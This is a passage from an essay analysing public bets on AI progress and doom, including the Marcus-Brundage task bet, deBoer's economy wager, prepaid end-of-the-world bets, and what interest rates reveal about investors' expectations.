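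The choice of charity is still at stake. Suppose each man thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at the other's charity as at his own. If Brundage loses, $20,000 goes to Marcus's charity instead of his own, which is as bad for him as wasting $4,000. If he wins, Marcus's $2,000 goes to Brundage's charity, a gain worth $400 to him. The ratio is still ten to one, so the break-even point is still 91%, but the stakes are four-fifths smaller. They would be zero if both men favoured the same charity.

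Reputation probably matters more to both of them than the money, and their reputational stakes do not follow the ten-to-one ratio. Marcus has published predictions about the limits of neural networks since 2001, and losing on a list he largely wrote himself would hurt him far more than losing $2,000. But most of that embarrassment would come from having published the list and the date, even with no money at stake. The bet is therefore a weak costly signal, although the two forecasts behind it are unusually clear.

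### The ten tasks in late 2026

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He is not a neutral judge, because he is a party to the bet, but his previous forecast about the list was marked correct by Taylor. Marcus had predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and Taylor judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading test but not any four.

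His count is hardest to defend on the proof task. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence blog post that scores its author's own forecasts, reports that by mid-August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude and the proof checker Lean. Formalising a known proof whose ingredients are already in a library should be easier than finding and formalising a new one.

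A perfect score on 20 papers is still a strict requirement, since a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time. It is less strict than it looks because the system can keep trying until Lean accepts its work. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, so someone has to read it.

The evidence on games is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after months of play, and a month later Anthropic's newer model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Both games are decades old, while the task requires success at almost any new game within hours. In Slay the Spire 2, a recent card game, agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs on the easiest setting and none of 21 on a slightly harder one.

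A judge can look up every fact in the biographies and every case in the legal briefs, but the terms don't specify how many samples the AI must get right. Writing one flawless obituary is much easier than writing a thousand in a row. In September, Marcus complained more generally that machines still make things up. The coding task has a similar gap, since testing can expose a bug but can rarely prove that 10,000 lines contain none.

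Planned Obsolescence found that AI progress on its milestones was perhaps 30% to 50% faster than its author had forecast in January, but described AI agents' writing as still poor. The books and screenplays therefore look unpromising for Brundage, and scientific discovery is his most plausible route to an eighth task. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but said that Alpöge had guided the AI for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. If the judges agree with Marcus, the proof fails the requirement of little or no human involvement.

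OpenAI's results of October 2026 may be a better candidate, because an internal model produced them. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that the company had disclosed too little about how the model did so, and said the system might be a step toward AGI or merely a clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to verify. That distinction doesn't matter to the bet, which is about whether AI can make discoveries of Nobel caliber. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so much may depend on whether the judges count a theorem as a scientific discovery.

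### Who decides

Bettors can misjudge their own results, as Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, once did. In June 2022 he bet that within three years an AI image generator would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes, with every element in its place. That September he announced that Google's Imagen had done it, but an independent evaluation found that it hadn't. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also fell short when he tested them in January 2024. According to his *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025), ChatGPT 4o finally won him the bet.

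Alexander's forecast proved correct, but he was wrong to claim in September 2022 that it had already come true. If his opponent had accepted that claim, AI would have been recorded as mastering these scenes within three months, when it actually took almost the full three years. People disagreed about whether a picture matched its description even though the five prompts were fixed in advance and the test was a simple count. The term "Oscar-caliber" leaves far more room for disagreement.

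Litt, who had questioned Marcus's proof task, made the opposite choice in a bet of his own. In March 2025 he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds, $750 against $250, that AI would not be writing number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, by 2030. Litt was the judge. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced several new mathematical results. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* quotes him saying that the condition "still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon".

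By conceding, Litt gave up any remaining chance of winning. A 10% chance would have been worth $100, since winning instead of losing would have left him $1,000 better off. Caplan kept his exam bet with Barnett open in a similar position, which was the better financial decision. Litt could also have protected his money by judging harshly. Because he did neither, an observer can be fairly sure that he had changed his mind, and his explanation is more useful than the payment. He had chosen the bet's condition on the assumption that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but found that its best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

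### Freddie deBoer's seventeen conditions

Freddie deBoer, a writer who thinks people greatly exaggerate AI's effects, chose economic statistics because they seem to avoid these quarrels. In February 2026 he offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions, all of which must hold for deBoer to win. For example, unemployment must not exceed 18%, inflation-adjusted output must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its 2026 level, and no "BLS occupational category" (a Bureau of Labor Statistics job classification) may lose half its jobs.

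If each of the 17 conditions had a 90% chance of holding and all were independent, deBoer would have a 0.9¹⁷, or 17%, chance of winning. Traders on Manifold, who use play money, gave him a 61% chance. They also bet on the conditions separately in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, where five of them stood at 86%, 85%, 85%, 78% and 71%. If those five were independent, they would all hold 34% of the time. The 61% figure makes sense because the conditions tend to fail together. An upheaval that put a fifth of Americans out of work would probably violate several other conditions too, and without such an upheaval nearly all of them should hold.

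The 71% was for the job-category condition. Even with the Bureau's statistics, traders could not agree whether "category" meant one of the Bureau's broad groups or a narrow occupation such as interpreters and translators, which AI might halve without affecting anything else. The economist Arnold Kling made the same criticism in *AI and the Economy*, where he thought deBoer might have been rash to stake the bet on some tiny sub-category.

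Most of the other limits are very wide. One trader pointed out that deBoer would still win if the economy changed in unprecedented ways but stayed just inside them. DeBoer replied to similar complaints under Kling's post that tighter limits could make him lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI. Unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier, during the pandemic.

Alexander declined the 2029 date. He replied that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s, that large economic effects might take a few more years, and that he would make the same bet for 2036 (quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, 2026). DeBoer considered this an evasion. TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarises his complaint that AI enthusiasts make extravagant claims and retreat to longer deadlines when pressed.

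The complaint would be fair if Alexander had predicted an upheaval by 2029. According to Taylor's collection, he said in 2025 that AI would be able to replace more than half of humans within five years, which is bolder than his reply to deBoer, but the deadline is still 2030. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) later gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that it would then take less than three years to do half of them in practice. Multiplying the two gives about 6%. A smaller disruption could break one of deBoer's conditions, but someone with these beliefs has no obvious reason to accept an even-odds bet on 2029.

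His counter-offer looks less safe on the same figures, which imply a roughly one-in-five chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by 2036 if the two delays are independent. Betting on that year makes sense for Alexander only if he expects a much smaller change to break at least one of the 17 conditions, which is plausible given how many there are.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, so a refusal from him would have been more revealing. His prediction was about tasks rather than job losses, but a 2029 deadline would have left well over a year for the effects on jobs to appear. The result in 2029 may settle little about the larger dispute, since Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning by then but expected many or all of the conditions to fail within six to eight years.

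## Bets that cannot pay out if the world ends

DeBoer's bet assumes that both men will be alive in 2029 to settle it. People who think AI may kill everyone cannot assume that. If they make an ordinary bet on extinction and are right, nobody will be left to pay them, and if they are wrong, they will owe money. They should refuse such a bet no matter how likely they think extinction is, so refusing it is not evidence of what they believe.

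The usual solution is a prepaid bet, in which the optimist pays at the start. The pessimist keeps the money if the world ends and otherwise returns it with a premium. Garett Jones, another George Mason economist, called the idea "uninsurance" on Econlib (2012), because the pessimist collects early and pays only if things turn out fine. One of his readers pointed to a similar proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky made such a bet with Caplan in January 2017.

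### The terms of the 2017 bet

Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are living on Earth's surface on that date.

Yudkowsky wins only if AGI that no human controls is also diverting most of the resources humanity could have used, including those beyond Earth, to things of little human value. Caplan would win if someone deliberately used an AGI under their control to end the world in a particular way, but Yudkowsky would win if someone merely built an AGI and turned it loose. If everyone still appears to be here, the world counts as not having ended, regardless of arguments about simulations or deceptive AI. Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if that person inherits more than $200 from him.

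Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect if it ended. The rule on human-directed AI therefore makes the bet match Yudkowsky's claim more closely, but it seems unlikely to change who gets paid.

### A loan at 5.5%

Money that doubles in 13 years earns about 5.5% a year. Because the $200 rises with prices, this is a real interest rate, meaning the return after inflation. In a comment on Caplan's post, Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended.

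Let p be the pessimist's credence in doom before the repayment date, T years away, and let r be the real rate at which they discount later payments for ordinary reasons. In today's money, the $200 costs them 200(1 − p)/(1 + r)^T on average. They gain from the bet if this is less than $100, which means

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T/2.

Over 13 years, Yudkowsky's break-even credence in the world ending is 50% if his annual discount rate is zero, 35% if it is 2% and 6% if it is 5%. An observer who does not know his discount rate can infer very little from his acceptance of the bet.

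Even these thresholds hold only if he had no better way to borrow. Extinction would cancel a bank loan too. A $100 loan at 3% real interest would leave him owing $147 in 2030 instead of the $200 he would owe Caplan, so he should prefer the bank however likely he thinks extinction is. Someone who takes Caplan's money anyway either cannot borrow cheaply or wants something from the bet besides the cash.

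Yudkowsky explained in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. He asked to bet on the end of the world so that Caplan's winning streak would work in humanity's favour. He warned that the bet was not necessarily "a strong epistemic stance", but added that readers might draw conclusions from his instinct that survival to 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

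Bryan Caplan called his end-of-the-world bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than doom. Neither man was simply reporting how likely he thought doom was, and the amount was small enough that one reader said it didn't seem like a costly bet at all.

### Will the pessimist repay?

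Caplan also faces counterparty risk, the chance that Yudkowsky cannot or will not pay. Either default or doom would cost him the $200 repayment. If he could otherwise earn 2% a year, his $100 would grow to $129, so he profits on average only if the chance of repayment is at least about 65%. The chance of default must therefore be below about 35% if he rules out doom, or below 28% if he allows a 10% chance of doom.

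One of Caplan's readers thought the main uncertainty was whether both men would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. Another suggested that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness depended on his views about AI, presumably because someone who expects the world to end has less reason to save. Jones had built the risk of default into his price. He suggested repaying $2 in 12 years for $1 today with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. Doubling the repayment compensates for a 50% chance of default, assuming $2 is fair when repayment is certain.

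The possibility of default also makes the bet weaker evidence of what the borrower believes, because someone who doesn't intend to repay gains even if they think the world has no chance of ending. Collateral would rule such people out, but a pessimist who must lock up $200 to receive $100 has less money to spend before the end than someone who never bet. Yudkowsky raised this objection when others proposed larger bets of this kind. The bet works best for a pessimist who can repay out of later earnings, or who can pledge something they will keep using, such as a house.

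### Greg Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who fears that AI will soon kill everyone, has made two prepaid bets. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the first. Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The terms do not mention AI, so nothing would be owed if another cause, such as an asteroid, killed everyone before then.

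Colbourn (spelled "Colburn" in Caplan's post) made the second bet with Caplan. Caplan (2026) announced on 21 April that he had paid Colbourn $250 and would receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan described these as the terms Yudkowsky had accepted, but his money would double in 3.7 years, compared with 13 in the Yudkowsky bet.

| Bet | Years to repayment | Real interest rate | Break-even credence in doom at r = 2% | At r = 5% |
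|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 | 20.8% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.70 | 20.6% | 46% | 40% |

The shorter bets are more informative because ordinary interest explains less of the premium. At r = 2%, the pessimist in the 2017 bet needed to expect about a 3% chance of doom a year, while Colbourn needed about 15% a year in 2026.

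When he made the bet with Grilo, Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. In the discussion that followed, he estimated about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, which is close to break-even. He also expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived, and he thought PauseAI could do more with €10,000 in 2024 than with €20,000 in 2028.

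Several readers told him to borrow the money instead. He replied that banks would not lend to him without a stable income, and that interest on loans against his cryptocurrency was about 10% and might rise above 15%. At a steady 10% he would have owed about €14,200, so the bet costs him at least €5,800 more if the world survives. He said he made the bet mainly as a signal. One critic objected that bets made for publicity make it harder to infer people's real beliefs from bets in general.

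The objection is fair, but this bet has the structure of a costly signal. Someone who privately thought doom impossible would expect to pay the whole extra €5,800, twice as much as someone who thought it 50% likely. If Colbourn means to repay and the publicity was worth €4,000 to him, the bet made sense only if he believed something like what he said.

Grilo's acceptance is much less informative about his beliefs. He puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, but he needed only a 60% chance of repayment to do better than a stock fund returning 5%. He expected to receive 90% of the possible benefit, so someone who gave extinction a 10% chance by 2028 and trusted Colbourn completely would have found the bet equally attractive.

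Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, but he and the people who wanted to bet against him struggled to find a way to guarantee repayment. He had heard that a court probably would not enforce a contract secured on his house. An escrow account would tie up his money, and an automated cryptocurrency contract would need far more collateral than the sum at stake.

### Should sincere pessimists borrow heavily?

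At the end of his 2026 post, Caplan wrote that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thought pessimists obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is Cowen's old argument that people's finances reveal what they believe, which Caplan had rejected for most other questions.

One reply is that pessimists may find it hard to borrow, as Colbourn's trouble with banks illustrates. Lenders look at income and collateral, so believing that the world will end doesn't help someone get a loan. A pessimist may also have little use for the money. A tenth holiday in a year adds less enjoyment than the first, and someone who wants to prevent the catastrophe may need time or influence more than cash.

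Most pessimists also think they may well survive and have to repay. Suppose someone earns the same amount this year and next, can borrow without interest, and gets the same benefit from every doubling of their spending. If they think there is a 10% chance that everyone will die before next year, they should borrow about 5% of a year's income, rising to a third if they think the chance is 50%. They could reasonably borrow more over a longer period, but moderate pessimism does not require the reckless debt that Caplan describes. Colbourn, who at one point put the chance of doom at about 60%, also gave a moral reason not to borrow recklessly. He blamed the danger from AI on people who damage what everyone shares for short-term gain, and he did not want to act that way by running up debts he might not honour.

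Caplan still has a point, because people who expect to die early do change their plans. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite both findings in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. So if someone says that doom is nearly certain within five years but still saves heavily for retirement, there is some reason to doubt them. The absence of large debts is much weaker evidence against someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% by 2050.

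### What interest rates reveal about investors

Chow and his co-authors applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. If investors expected extinction, they would see less point in saving. If they expected AI to make everyone rich, they would also save less, because they would want to spend more while they were still comparatively poor. In both cases lenders would demand higher interest. The standard formula is

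r = ρ + σg,

where ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the risk of death, g is expected growth, and σ measures how strongly they want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%. One paper estimated that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to that rate. It concluded that either such AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply. But rates are poor evidence about doom in particular, because in the paper's main model, changing the chance that the AI is hostile from zero to 100% raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

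Critics doubt that even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates is reliable. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI could make future goods much better without making them more expensive. A dollar would then buy more satisfaction later than now, so people would save more and rates would fall. Uncertainty about the future can also encourage saving.

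Interest rates have tended to fall on AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

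The simplest model Andrews and Farboodi use implies that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is hard to take literally. If the reductions added up, 30 releases would have removed almost three percentage points of yearly risk, so investors must have feared at least that much risk beforehand. Yields may also have moved for reasons unrelated to that fear. AI may enrich wealthy people who save a large share of their gains, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Investors seem to take AI seriously, but nobody can yet convert bond yields into a probability of doom. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers are still debating how AI will affect interest rates.

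### Winning when money matters less

A bettor can survive to collect and still find the winnings worth less than expected. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, betting that AI would soon cause explosive growth in the United States. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the MacAskill side wins if real output per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. Measuring from the earlier peak excludes rebounds from recessions. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

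At 4 to 1 odds, the bet breaks even if the probability of explosive growth is 20%, assuming a dollar is worth the same in both outcomes. But a dollar may be worth less after explosive growth, when most people are richer. If it is worth m times as much to the bettors as it would be without explosive growth, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 4m), which is 33% when m is one half and 50% when m is one quarter.

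If m is one half, meaning money is worth half as much to each side after explosive growth, MacAskill's side should accept the bet only if they think explosive growth is more than 33% likely, rather than the stated 20%. Moll's side would pay in the world where money matters less to them, so they could accept even if they thought explosive growth was 30% likely. For someone who expects AI to take their job, m could be above one, and betting on explosive growth would work as insurance.

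If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that donations will achieve far less by then, because humanity will either have lost already or have plenty of funding. On that view, m is very low for him, so he would need to be much more than 20% confident to accept the bet.

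The parties put no money in escrow and rely on one another's reputations. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok thought that neither side was bullshitting and that he would side with Moll. The stakes support his view that both sides are sincere, since Ho alone would owe $200,000, which is a lot to risk for publicity.

Karnofsky can win his bet with Caplan if world output either booms or collapses. At face value, he needs a 17% chance of winning to break even. If his income followed world output and each doubling of it brought him the same benefit, he would need a 44% chance if he could win only through a fourfold boom, but 9% if only through a collapse to half. Caplan's terms also cancel the payment if either man dies, so Karnofsky would gain nothing from a catastrophe that killed them both.

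### Betting on earlier events

The two sides can avoid most of these problems by betting on something that will happen while money is still useful. Chow and his co-authors suggest betting against long-term government bonds. If real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would profit without relying on a particular opponent to pay. They report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made a bet of this kind. Such a bet fails if AI kills everyone before investors see the danger. An AI boom should also raise rates, so the bet doesn't show whether the bettor expects a catastrophe or a boom.

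Pessimists can also bet that governments will adopt protective policies, such as a moratorium on new data centres. A pessimist who thinks a moratorium would save lives would be paid if it passed, when they would be more likely to live to spend the money. But optimists and pessimists may agree about the chance of a moratorium, and a pessimist who bets on one at poor odds may only be showing how much they would value money if it passed.

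Bets on jobs or on what AI can do are simpler. Grilo later bet the forecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment in 2027 would be below 8%. If a pessimist gives an early event a 60% chance and an optimist gives it 20%, both expect to gain from a bet priced at 40%, and neither has to trust the other for decades.

People who disagree about whether AI will end the world often struggle to find an earlier event to bet on. Two people can agree about everything AI will do by 2028 and still disagree about whether it will then kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent many hours looking for suitable bets about AI progress, and eventually made some.

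When the two sides disagree about an early event, the result is evidence about doom only to the extent that their disagreement comes from their larger theories. Suppose the event is three times as likely if the pessimist's theory is right as if it is wrong. An observer who gave the theory a 10% chance should raise that to 25% if the event happens. Colbourn forecast that AGI would arrive within five years and that it would then probably kill everyone. A bet on the arrival of AGI would test only the first forecast.
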